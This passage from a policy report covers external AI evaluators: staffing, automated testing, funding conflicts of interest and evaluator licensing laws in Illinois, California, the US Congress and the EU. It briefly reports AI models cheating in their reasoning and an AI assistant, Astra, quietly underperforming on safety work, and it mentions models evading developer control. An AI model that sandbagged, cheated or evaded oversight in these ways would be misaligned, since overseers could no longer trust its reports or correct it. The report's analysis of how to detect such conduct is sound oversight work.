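Evaluators could recruit from other fields, though people disagree about how much METR has done so. In an online exchange, a METR employee said that only two or three of its staff had held full-time jobs in technical AI safety before joining. Another participant replied that about half the people on the staff list had been around the field for four to eight years. They could both be right, because someone can be around a field for years without working in it full-time.

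METR gives candidates coding tests, take-home tasks and a trial of about two days in its office, according to its careers page. Employers would need fewer of these checks if they could rely on an established qualification. A training programme could use similar exercises. For example, an instructor might hide a fault, such as a broken tool or an open internet connection, in the set-up of a published evaluation. Trainees would repeat the evaluation on an open-weight model, find the fault, estimate its effect on the result and document their reasoning.

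Such a course would be fairly cheap and would not need a developer's permission, but it could not give trainees experience with unreleased models or a company's internal records. It would also need experienced instructors, who would have to take time away from live assessments. Irwin warns that training may take longer than many people realise.

Secondments would fill some of the gaps left by a course. A developer's engineer who spent six months with an evaluator could explain how monitoring or training works in practice. An assessor who worked inside a developer would learn the same things directly. But a secondment moves a skilled person between employers without adding anyone to the field, at least until that person has trained others. The engineer also couldn't credibly judge the company they planned to return to.

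Two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, told Irwin they were working on a bill under which the government would do some of the evaluation while private evaluators built capacity. This would give private evaluators time to train people, but the government would hire from the same small pool of assessors.

### Professional qualifications and large audit firms

In June 2025, specialists in law, engineering, standards and auditing met in Seville to begin turning AI auditing into a profession. They found limited agreement on the qualifications auditors need and no consensus on methods, measures or benchmarks, according to *The Seville Declaration on the Professionalisation of AI Auditing* (2025), from the compliance firm A-LIGN. They committed to defining core competencies and testing a "minimum viable audit" for different uses of AI. A working group led by an A-LIGN executive has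 produced a body of knowledge for auditors.

A qualification of this kind could show that someone knows how to document evidence, protect confidential information and report a conflict of interest, but it would be much weaker evidence that they can get a model to perform at its best. The technical part of the syllabus would also go out of date quickly. METR's evaluation posting describes its best-known test, the time horizon, as "close to saturation" and says a replacement is in development. A practical examination, renewed every year or two, would be more informative than a written one. Governments should be careful not to make any qualification compulsory too soon, because many of the best current testers don't have one.

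Large audit and consulting firms already employ many people who are used to checking records and questioning clients' claims. These staff could take over much of the specialists' routine work. If each team of six had two technical specialists and four auditors to handle records, interviews and follow-up, only 36 of the 108 places in the earlier estimate would require a specialist. That division would suit a review of company practices better than a cyber test, which is mostly technical work.

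The firms would still have to find the specialists. Accenture has them in Faculty, but other firms would have to compete with METR and the developers for the same people. Many large firms also sell other services to AI companies, which raises questions about their independence. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at AVERI, told Irwin that continuous auditing was "a really intensive ask" but not insurmountable.

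### Automated testing

AI systems already do some of evaluators' work. One that METR used to review GPT-5's reasoning in 2025 detected many cases of cheating. A team of six could not read the hundreds of millions of transcripts that Anthropic searched after its security incidents. Shared software also saves labour. METR has released Hawk, its system for running large-scale evaluations, so that other evaluators and governments do not have to build their own.

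AI systems are less useful for deciding what to test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, another task that depends on judgement. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

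How much time AI could save depends on how much of an assessment is routine. Suppose that running tests and reading transcripts takes 60 of the 120 days of work in an evaluation, and AI cuts this part by 80%. The total falls to 72 days, 40% less, and about 65 assessors could in principle do the work of 108. Even if AI did the routine part instantly and perfectly, the evaluator would still need 60 days for design, judgement and writing.

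The best AI assistants usually come from the companies under assessment. An assistant may share weaknesses with the model it is checking, or underperform on safety work without saying so, as Astra did at OpenAI. Evaluators can reduce this risk by using assistants from more than one developer and planting known faults in the transcripts. If an assistant finds only 70 of 100 planted cases of cheating, people will have to read more of the transcripts themselves. Finding 99 would be more reassuring, but only about the kinds of cheating the evaluator planted.

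## Paying for evaluation while keeping it independent

AI developers are the obvious customers for outside evaluation, because they have the money and need the work done. But if a developer pays an evaluator and can choose a different one next year, the evaluator has a reason to avoid reporting bad news. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an evaluator considering an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?"

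Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $1 million a year, and the evaluator hopes to keep the work for another four years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract from 10% to 50%, the report costs the evaluator $1.6 million in expected income. The evaluator could protect that money without lying, by accepting a weak explanation for a surprisingly low score or putting off an awkward test until the next assessment.

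Who chooses the evaluator matters as well as who pays, because a developer's choice can distort results even if every evaluator is honest. Evaluators differ in how they interpret unclear evidence, such as METR's data on the pace of Anthropic's research. A developer choosing among five evaluators can pick the most lenient, and the public then gets that evaluator's opinion.

### Enron's auditor

The American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved its accounts. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for the audit and about $27 million for consulting and other work, so objecting to the accounts would have risked more than the audit fee. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the case as a warning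 and says that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client.

Enron's fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm had good reason to audit Enron strictly. But the partners who worked with Enron benefited from keeping the client, while the whole firm bore the risk to its reputation. The scandal destroyed Andersen within a year. An AI evaluator's size is therefore weak evidence that it will be honest.

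In 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which changed the terms on which auditors work for American public companies:

- An audit firm cannot sell most kinds of consulting to a company it audits.
- A committee of independent directors, not the company's managers, hires the auditor and sets its fee.
- The partner leading an audit has to hand over to someone else after five years. Members of the audit team have to wait a year before taking a senior finance job at the client.
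- A new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects audit firms and can punish them. Listed companies fund most of its work through compulsory fees.

Companies still pay their own auditors, but under tighter rules than before. No comparable rules bind AI developers and their evaluators. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce borrows a little from one of the auditing rules, because an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report and can hear disputes. OpenAI must still approve each person Transluce sends.

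A field experiment in Gujarat, India, gives more direct evidence of how payment affects findings. Factories there hired and paid private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the experiment changed this system for a randomly chosen group of factories. Auditors were assigned to these factories at random and received a fixed fee from a central pool, and a second team repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

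Under the ordinary system, auditors regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Under the new system, they were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much the source of payment mattered by itself. Pollution is also easier to check than AI risk, since a second team can take another reading from the same chimney, while no such reading exists to check an AI evaluator's judgement that sabotage is unlikely. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that when companies choose and pay their own inspectors, those inspectors can routinely mislead the public without a scandal exposing them.

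### Where evaluators get their money

METR relies on donations. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay commitments over several years. For example, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a single philanthropic initiative, more than METR's total contributions that year. If METR grew to 50 staff and each cost $500,000 a year, including equipment, $71 million would last almost three years.

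METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments. Its donors include the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the British institute AISI and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from its contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Why donate?* also rules out gifts from employees of frontier AI companies or made at their direction. The rule used to be looser. METR's founder, posting on a forum as elizabethbarnes, once wrote that METR was open to donations from such employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding.

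METR does get free access to developers' models. This can be worth a lot of money, as the theft of $600,000 of its credits showed. If a developer ended this free access, METR could use donations to pay for public models, but it couldn't buy access to unreleased ones.

AVERI accepts a wider range of donors. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* lists foundations, the AI Underwriting Company, Fathom, and several current and former employees of frontier AI companies, none of them current executives. No donor provides more than half of its money. Five developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have also offered AVERI free use of their models. These ties matter less for a body that writes about audits than for one that performs them, but AVERI also plans some pilot audits with companies.

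Some evaluators have investors, such as Vals AI, which announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026. This money can free an evaluator from depending on its customers for a few years, but investors eventually expect a return, and the most likely buyers of evaluations include the companies being evaluated. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* describes a similar conflict of interest at private firms that test models with hidden questions, because leading developers are also their clients.

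In 2025, Koivula and Tlaie called philanthropic support for evaluators unpredictable and insufficient. METR's recent fundraising suggests that this is no longer true for the best-known evaluator. It is weaker evidence that donors would fund a new organisation with no reputation that wants to test AI models for biological weapons capabilities.

### Anthropic and Accenture

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced a much larger commercial partner, Accenture, whose Faculty business would test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside the AI company (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. That is $200 million a year from each company, nearly 15 times what METR received in 2024. These are expected investments rather than fees, so they do not show how much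 Accenture will earn from evaluating Anthropic.

Anthropic and Accenture already had a close commercial relationship. In December 2025, they announced a joint business group of about 30,000 Accenture professionals who would be trained to use Claude, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches broad AI collaboration with Accenture* (2025). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

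Accenture buys Anthropic's products, helps its clients adopt them and is paid by Anthropic to evaluate them. If its evaluators found Claude dangerous, Accenture could lose evaluation work, and its consultants would have to explain the finding to clients they had encouraged to use the model. Andersen had a similar problem, because a strict audit could have cost it consulting income.

Accenture also has reasons to want accurate findings, because it relies on Claude in its own business and clients could blame it for an accident. But the auditor Arthur Andersen had a reputation to lose too, and it still approved Enron's accounts.

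The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly because of the "importance and urgency of this work", but that long-term funding "should come from pooled or government sources". Anthropic had proposed the same long-term funding in June, in its Advanced AI Framework. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* adds that the deal is not exclusive, so Anthropic can bring in other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers.

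Because no pooled fund exists, urgency is a fair reason for Anthropic to pay an evaluator itself, but it is a weaker reason for choosing Accenture, a business partner. If Anthropic argues that few other firms have the necessary staff, it should have a second evaluator without commercial ties repeat some of Accenture's most important work. METR's team at Anthropic, which METR funds itself, could do part of this if it has time.

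### The evaluators' open letter

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published a letter with a stricter view of commercial ties. They included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and all signed in a personal capacity. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says that developers should not own or govern the evaluators they embed, and that the evaluators should not have "other significant commercial business" with the developers or accept any reward that depends on their findings.

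On a plain reading, Accenture fails the second condition. The signatories would still let a developer pay an evaluator a fixed fee, because they object only to payment that depends on the result. But a developer can decline to renew the contract after an unfavorable result, so the evaluator's income can still depend on what it finds, even if the contract doesn't say so. In their letter, the signatories partly address this by asking for funding that evaluators can count on after unflattering findings, and for protection against retaliatory lawsuits. They don't say who would provide the funding.

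The signatories also want each developer to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. This would make it harder for a developer to benefit from picking one lenient evaluator. According to The Straits Times, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a related point when he warned that a handful of entities should not control oversight.

Staff of METR, Transluce, SecureBio and Vals AI signed the letter, and they stand to gain from a ban on commercial ties because it would exclude one of their largest competitors. That doesn't make the ban a bad idea, since American law imposes a similar one on financial auditors. But whoever turns the letter into a binding standard will have to define "significant". A limit based only on the share of an evaluator's revenue would favour very large firms. For example, it would have let Andersen keep Enron as a client.

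### Ties other than payment

METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs, provides the workspace and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce will, however, publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

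Access to models can influence an unpaid evaluator much as money can, as METR admitted in its *Frontier Risk Report*. A donor can replace lost income, but only the developer can provide an unreleased model, so better funding would remove only part of the pressure on METR.

Developers' efforts to protect secrets could make evaluators more dependent on them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* describes talks about preventing evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An evaluator with six equal clients keeps five-sixths of its income if one leaves after a harsh report, but an evaluator limited to one client could lose all of it. Applying the restriction to individual assessors rather than whole organisations would protect secrets with less damage to independence.

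Owning shares in a developer creates a more direct conflict of interest. Koivula and Tlaie point out that assessors who come from AI companies often cannot sell their shares for some time. Someone holding $2 million of a developer's stock would lose $100,000 if an unfavourable report cut the share price by 5%. Evaluators should keep such people off assessments of that developer until they have sold their shares. This is a real loss when specialists are scarce, because it may exclude the people who understand the developer best.

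A developer may also want to buy the evaluator. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but any start-up whose likely buyers include the companies it assesses has a strong financial reason to impress them, even if the assessments are free.

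Assessors may hope for a job at the developer, and this is hard to police because the hope can affect a report even if nobody makes an offer. A waiting period before assessors can take such a job helps, but it also makes evaluation a less attractive career. An evaluation organization could pay people during the wait, or apply the rule only to those who led an assessment.

Donors have interests of their own. The AI Underwriting Company, one of AVERI's donors, would probably get more business if audits became routine, and Fathom lobbies for outside checks. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. That rule excludes direct payment, but an evaluator could follow it and still share friends, former colleagues or donors with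 a developer.

Philanthropic money can also bias an evaluator towards alarm. A donor who gives because they fear a catastrophe may be more impressed by a frightening report than by a dull one. Pressure from donors and pressure from developers may affect different findings, so one doesn't cancel out the other. Evaluators should publish their donors and the amounts, and should take no more than a modest share of their funding from any one donor.

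### Who could pay and who could choose

The table compares six remedies. Random assignment and rotation only change who does the work, so they need a separate source of money.

| Remedy | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled industry fund | Developers, by an agreed formula | The fund's managers | Developers influence the managers or stop contributing |
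| Compulsory levy | Developers, by law | A regulator or independent body | Developers lobby for a low rate or a weak chooser |
| Public budget | Taxpayers | A government | Ministers cut the budget or protect national champions |
| Insurance | Developers, through premiums | The insurer | The insurer ignores losses beyond its limit |
| Random assignment | Any of the above | A lottery among qualified evaluators | Too few evaluators qualify, or the winner lacks the right skills |
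| Rotation | Any of the above | Depends on the scheme | Each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems |

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) give the most detailed proposal for a pooled fund. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Top companies' capital spending at the time ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie compare this with the average audit fee of a large American company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the evaluators.

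Six companies paying these amounts would raise $60 million to $300 million. The earlier estimate of demand was 108 assessors and about 30 operations staff. At $500,000 each, they would cost $69 million a year, and extra computing would add to that. The proposed rate could therefore support a serious programme if all six companies paid somewhat more than the minimum.

The formula uses capital spending, which covers what a company buys but not the computing power it rents. A developer that trained its models in another company's data centres could therefore owe very little. Counting spending on computing, whether bought or rented, would be fairer.

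Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. The Forum could act quickly, but it belongs to the developers, so it should have no say in who evaluates them. A company unhappy with a report could also leave a voluntary fund, just as it could end a contract. Requiring members to pay three years in advance would make a threat to leave less effective. Koivula and Tlaie would also give evaluators a protected way to report interference and penalise companies that retaliate.

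Developers could not opt out of a compulsory levy. The fees that pay for oversight of American auditors show that such a levy can work, but it requires legislation. Public funding, which already supports AISI and CAISI, avoids payment by developers. In the United States, however, President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC, so a large new public budget looks unlikely for now.

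Insurers might seem to have the best incentives, because they lose money if an evaluator misses a danger. Koivula and Tlaie trace this idea to Germany, where a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865. More than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it became the first of the TÜV inspection bodies. An AI insurer could offer lower premiums to developers that passed a credible evaluation.

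But a boiler explosion is limited to one site, and an AI catastrophe might not be. An insurer that covers losses up to $1 billion pays the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has good reason to investigate common failures but much less to pay for tests of rare disasters far beyond its limit. Koivula and Tlaie recognise that systemic risk makes insurance difficult and want laws that make developers clearly liable for harm, but even strict liability cannot make a company pay more than it has. Insurance is therefore a better way to fund evaluations of ordinary cyberattacks than of mass-casualty weapons or loss of control.

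The experiment in Gujarat supports random assignment, but AI has fewer evaluators to choose from. If only three organisations can assess loss of control, and one already works for the developer's main competitor, only two remain for random selection. Koivula and Tlaie favour replacing an evaluator after a set period, as British rules require for auditors of listed companies, but this would soon run into the same shortage. For now, replacing the lead assessors while keeping the organisation would preserve more of what the team has learned.

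A cheaper first step would be to let each developer keep its main evaluator and have a pooled fund choose a second one at random and pay it to repeat a sample of the work. The first evaluator would not know in advance which tests the second would repeat. If their findings differed, both would publish their results. The fund could not, however, force the developer to give the second evaluator access.

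## Licensing evaluators and requiring their use

A pooled fund could pay a second evaluator, but only a law can require a developer to give that evaluator access to its model. Governments can also decide who is qualified to evaluate models and what happens when a model fails an evaluation. Until they do, developers are free to ignore even an excellent evaluation.

Others can rely on an evaluator's opinion as a certificate when four things are in place: a written standard, accreditation for the evaluators who apply it, a duty on developers to use them, and a consequence for failing. By late 2026, no government had put all four in place for dangerous AI capabilities. Illinois requires audits from 2028 under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), but does not accredit the auditors. California passed two laws in September 2026 that recognise and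 register evaluators but do not require developers to hire them. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and *AB 1405* (2026) reproduce the laws' texts and earlier drafts. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go furthest, but it is still a bill.

| Measure | Who needs an evaluation | Who does it | Against what | From when | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the largest models with yearly revenue above $500 million | Any competent third party with no financial interest | The law's own rules and the developer's safety framework | 1 January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
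| California SB 813 | Nobody | Evaluators designated by the state | Criteria for evaluators, not models | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Evaluator can lose its designation |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody new | Registered auditors | Controls needed to comply with state law | 1 January 2029 | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit (bill) | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Any competent third party with no financial interest | The developer's safety framework | One year after enactment | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
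| FRONTIER Act, continuing assessment (bill) | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Federally licensed evaluators | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | One year after the first suitable licence | As above, plus possible emergency orders |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most advanced models | "Adequately qualified" independent evaluators | The Code's rules and the developer's risk criteria | Underlying duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
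| White House accord | Nobody | An auditor or evaluator of the company's choice | No set standard | September 2026 | None |

Illinois and the FRONTIER Act count a model as one of the largest if its training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Both define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Their lists of possible causes include a model evading its developer's control, which would cover autonomous replication.

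### Illinois audits developers against their own rules

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the other two states with such laws, California and New York, don't require independent audits. In Illinois, an auditor will check every year whether the developer has published a safety framework and followed it. The developer has to provide all materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but can make the auditor read them on its premises. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

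Such an audit might have caught the gap in Anthropic's biological filters sooner, because the auditor would have compared the company's rules with its systems.

But the developer writes the framework. The law requires the framework to cover certain subjects, such as the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, and lets the developer choose the thresholds. A company could set a very high threshold for replication and pass the audit without anyone having to ask whether the threshold was sensible. The audit would show only that the company follows its own framework, but a buyer might assume more from the word "certifying" above the lead auditor's signature.

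Nobody approves the auditor in advance. The law requires "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. A large accounting firm could perhaps meet this condition by having used a few specialist contractors. The law has no exception for developers that can't find a good auditor, so a developer facing the deadline has a reason to accept a mediocre one.

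The fine for a first violation is at most 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. That is about what Brundage and colleagues expect a moderately thorough audit to cost, so the fine alone would hardly deter a large developer from skipping one, though bad publicity and the higher fine for later violations might. Developers can also be fined for breaking their own frameworks, which gives an unfavourable audit some force but also gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague. The law gives no official the power to stop a release because of an audit.

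### California recognises evaluators without requiring them

SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to publish criteria for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private evaluators that a government recognises as fit to assess AI risks. The agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. It must also write procedures for suspending an IVO, for example after false statements in an audit report or lapses in cybersecurity.

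This is a start on accreditation, but the law states that no developer has to use an IVO, and the Office of Sen. McNerney, who wrote it, describes the framework as voluntary. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, so two IVOs could judge the same model differently. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version would have created a state commission to write standards for assessing AI systems. The final law drops the commission and relies on the agency, advised by working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

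The drafts collected by CalMatters also show how the legislature weakened the legal protection developers would get for passing. At first, a developer could have used a model's certificate as a defence when sued over harm from that model. Under a later draft, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the enacted law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit.

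That was probably the right choice for now. A legal shield would have given developers a strong reason to seek certificates, but also a reason to choose an evaluator that issued them easily. The weaker rule lets a court ask how good the audit was, but it leaves developers with little reason to pay for one.

AB 1405 mainly creates a register of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors will be able to sell or conduct a "covered" audit, which examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can copy itself would probably fall outside that definition unless it formed part of such a review. To register, an auditor supplies its business details, any certifications it holds, a description of up to 500 words and its standard procedures. It does not have to pass an examination. The register must state that a listing is not an endorsement by California.

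The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft as premature because the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors. According to Citizen Portal, the Chamber warned that a register without clear standards would "breed distrust". The objection has some merit, since customers may take a registration number as proof of skill. But a register also lets people report misconduct and gives the state a way to remove bad auditors.

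The independence rules are more substantial. Auditors cannot review their own work, and anyone who had material responsibility at the developer for the subject of an audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. Assessors cannot seek a job with the developer while the audit is under way. An earlier draft also barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards, but the final law doesn't, so an assessor could apply to the developer soon after signing a favourable report.

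### The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators nationally

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the bill still before House committees in September. It would require an annual audit much like the one in Illinois, and the very largest developers would also face continuing assessment by a federally licensed IVO.

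To get a licence, an evaluator would submit its methods, staff qualifications and plan for keeping up with new technology to an Under Secretary of Commerce. It would also have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. A licensed evaluator could subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists but would remain responsible for the whole. Subcontracting would help because no current evaluator covers biology, hacking and loss of control equally well.

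The IVO would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. This would prevent a developer from withholding unfavourable findings, which OpenAI had the legal right to do with METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to report this. The assessments would also cover models that a developer uses only internally.

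If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. None of the state laws connects an evaluator's finding so directly to the power to stop a model.

For less urgent failures, the developer would have 14 days to describe how it was responding to the recommended corrections, and the IVO would say whether it considered the response adequate. Later regulations would specify when corrections become mandatory. Fines for refusing access or missing a report could reach $1 million a day.

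The standard is the bill's weakest part. An IVO would judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. If a model had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a million deaths, the IVO would have to weigh an expected toll of 100 deaths against medical discoveries, profits and everything else the model might bring. Evaluators struggle to measure a single capability precisely, and they are not trained to estimate the benefits of a new technology. A model could also pass despite a large risk if it were profitable enough, even though most of the people exposed to the risk would not share the profits. If elected officials set a fixed limit on the risk, evaluators would instead judge whether a model exceeds it, which is closer to their expertise.

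A licensed IVO would have broad immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. People who were seriously injured, or representatives of those injured or killed, could sue only for wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, small nonprofits might refuse the work. But the immunity would leave a careless evaluator with little to fear except losing its licence.

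The government could revoke a licence if the evaluator departed from its plan, lost its independence or used obsolete methods. It could also do so if models the evaluator had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. That exception is sensible because it rewards evaluators for reporting faults.

BillTrack50 summarises the bill as overriding state laws that impose new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers. Illinois's audit rule might therefore last only until Congress passes the bill. CNBC reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has backed the IVO provision and said the company prefers federal requirements. A single national rule would spare evaluators from writing several versions of the same report, but it would remove the states' stricter rules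 even if federal officials were slow to enforce their own.

### What happens if no qualified evaluator is available

The EU's Code of Practice normally requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their most advanced models. The evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, experience evaluating models, adequate information security and an agreement to protect confidential information. The Code waives the requirement for external testing if a developer has searched early and still failed to appoint anyone suitable. It gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search.

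A developer that uses this exception must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. The Code also exempts a model that is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one already assessed.

Some exception is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, since otherwise a developer might have to hire an incompetent one or withhold a harmless model. But a developer could make its own search fail by offering only a week of testing, refusing deep access or demanding a veto over publication. METR or SecureBio might then turn the work down, and the developer could report that it had found no evaluator. The European Commission should ask to see the terms offered and each candidate's reasons for declining. It should also publish how often developers use the exception, which would help measure the shortage.

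The FRONTIER Act deals with the shortage by delaying developers' duty to use an IVO. The duty would begin one year after the government first licensed an IVO "with capacity to accept an engagement", so it would never begin if nobody qualified for a licence. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of June. If the first licence came six months later, the duty would begin around the end of 2028.

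This protects developers from an impossible demand, but a single licence would trigger the duty for all of them. An IVO that could take only one client could not assess OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the same time, and the bill's section on IVOs makes no exception for when every evaluator is fully booked. A better rule would begin the duty when licensed evaluators had enough combined capacity, and would apply it first to the developers with the most dangerous models.

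### The White House accord

The one-page accord that six companies signed in September 2026 makes each company responsible for developing its technology safely and encourages it to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding".

The accord sets no technical standard for the evaluation and no qualifications for the evaluator, so a company could keep this promise by hiring any firm to answer any question it chose. It also sets no penalty for breaking the promise. Its main effect may be to make a refusal embarrassing. It has had some practical influence, since OpenAI linked its November programme of outside assessments to it, but a company's signature is not evidence that anyone has checked its models.

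### Private evaluators, state institutes or an international body

Fathom, a nonprofit led by Andrew Freedman, proposed in June 2025 that governments license competing private organisations to verify AI safety. It later helped to draft the FRONTIER Act. Fathom argues that the bill sets one public standard but lets verifiers improve their methods, so the law doesn't lock in any particular test. The best argument for this approach is speed. If a legislature had written METR's time-horizon test into law in 2025, the strongest models would already be outgrowing it. Private organisations can also pay more than most governments and hire without civil-service procedures.

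But competition can favour lenient evaluators if developers choose who assesses them. Freedman told CNBC that, without government oversight, evaluators might "start rubber-stamping stuff". Licensing limits this leniency only if the regulator can recognise it.

Waiting for disasters would be a poor way to find a lenient evaluator. Suppose one approves five companies' models, and each company has a 1% chance of a catastrophe every year. There would be about a 60% chance that none of the five had one within ten years (0.99⁵⁰). In that case, the evaluator would have a perfect record and plenty of clients. The regulator therefore has to repeat some of the tests itself or pay someone to do so. The FRONTIER Act would let the regulator order extra assessments to reproduce an evaluator's findings, but would not require it to do this regularly.

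State institutes such as AISI avoid the problem of having clients who can take their business elsewhere. They are also better placed to use classified knowledge about weapons. A government could give them the right to enter a company and the power to act on what they find.

AISI and its American counterpart currently have no such power over developers, so a company that disliked their terms could refuse access, delay it or limit it to a few days. But under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can evaluate an advanced model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can fine a company that refuses access. The Commission still needs engineers to use this power, and the European AI Office already pays METR for technical help.

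Governments also have interests in the result, such as keeping a national company ahead of foreign rivals, and a new administration can change a state testing institute's priorities. The institute's tests would be more credible if its director had a fixed term and could publish without a minister's approval.

An international consortium would be harder for one government or company to control. Models cross borders as soon as developers release them, and ten countries repeating the same tests would waste scarce specialists. A shared body could test a model once and give all its members the result. Countries that do not trust each other's institutes might also accept its findings.

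The nearest existing body, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has no authority over developers. Its ten members do not include China. It was founded in November 2024 and took about 20 months to complete its first best-practice document, during which developers released and replaced several generations of models. Governments would also hesitate to share tests for biological or cyber weapons with foreign officials, because a good test shows which steps are difficult and how to tell when someone has mastered them.

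Private evaluators are the most realistic choice for routine assessments, since they already do much of this work. They need a state institute to repeat a sample of their tests and handle classified questions. An international body is better suited to agreeing on methods, at least until governments are willing to give it access and authority. The state institutes would still have a large task, and lawmakers who license private evaluators to save public money may be tempted not to fund the institutes' work.

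### Common standards are narrow

Evaluators need an agreed method of testing and an agreed limit that a model must not exceed. Work on methods is further along than work on limits. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers tests that a computer can score, mostly existing sets of questions.

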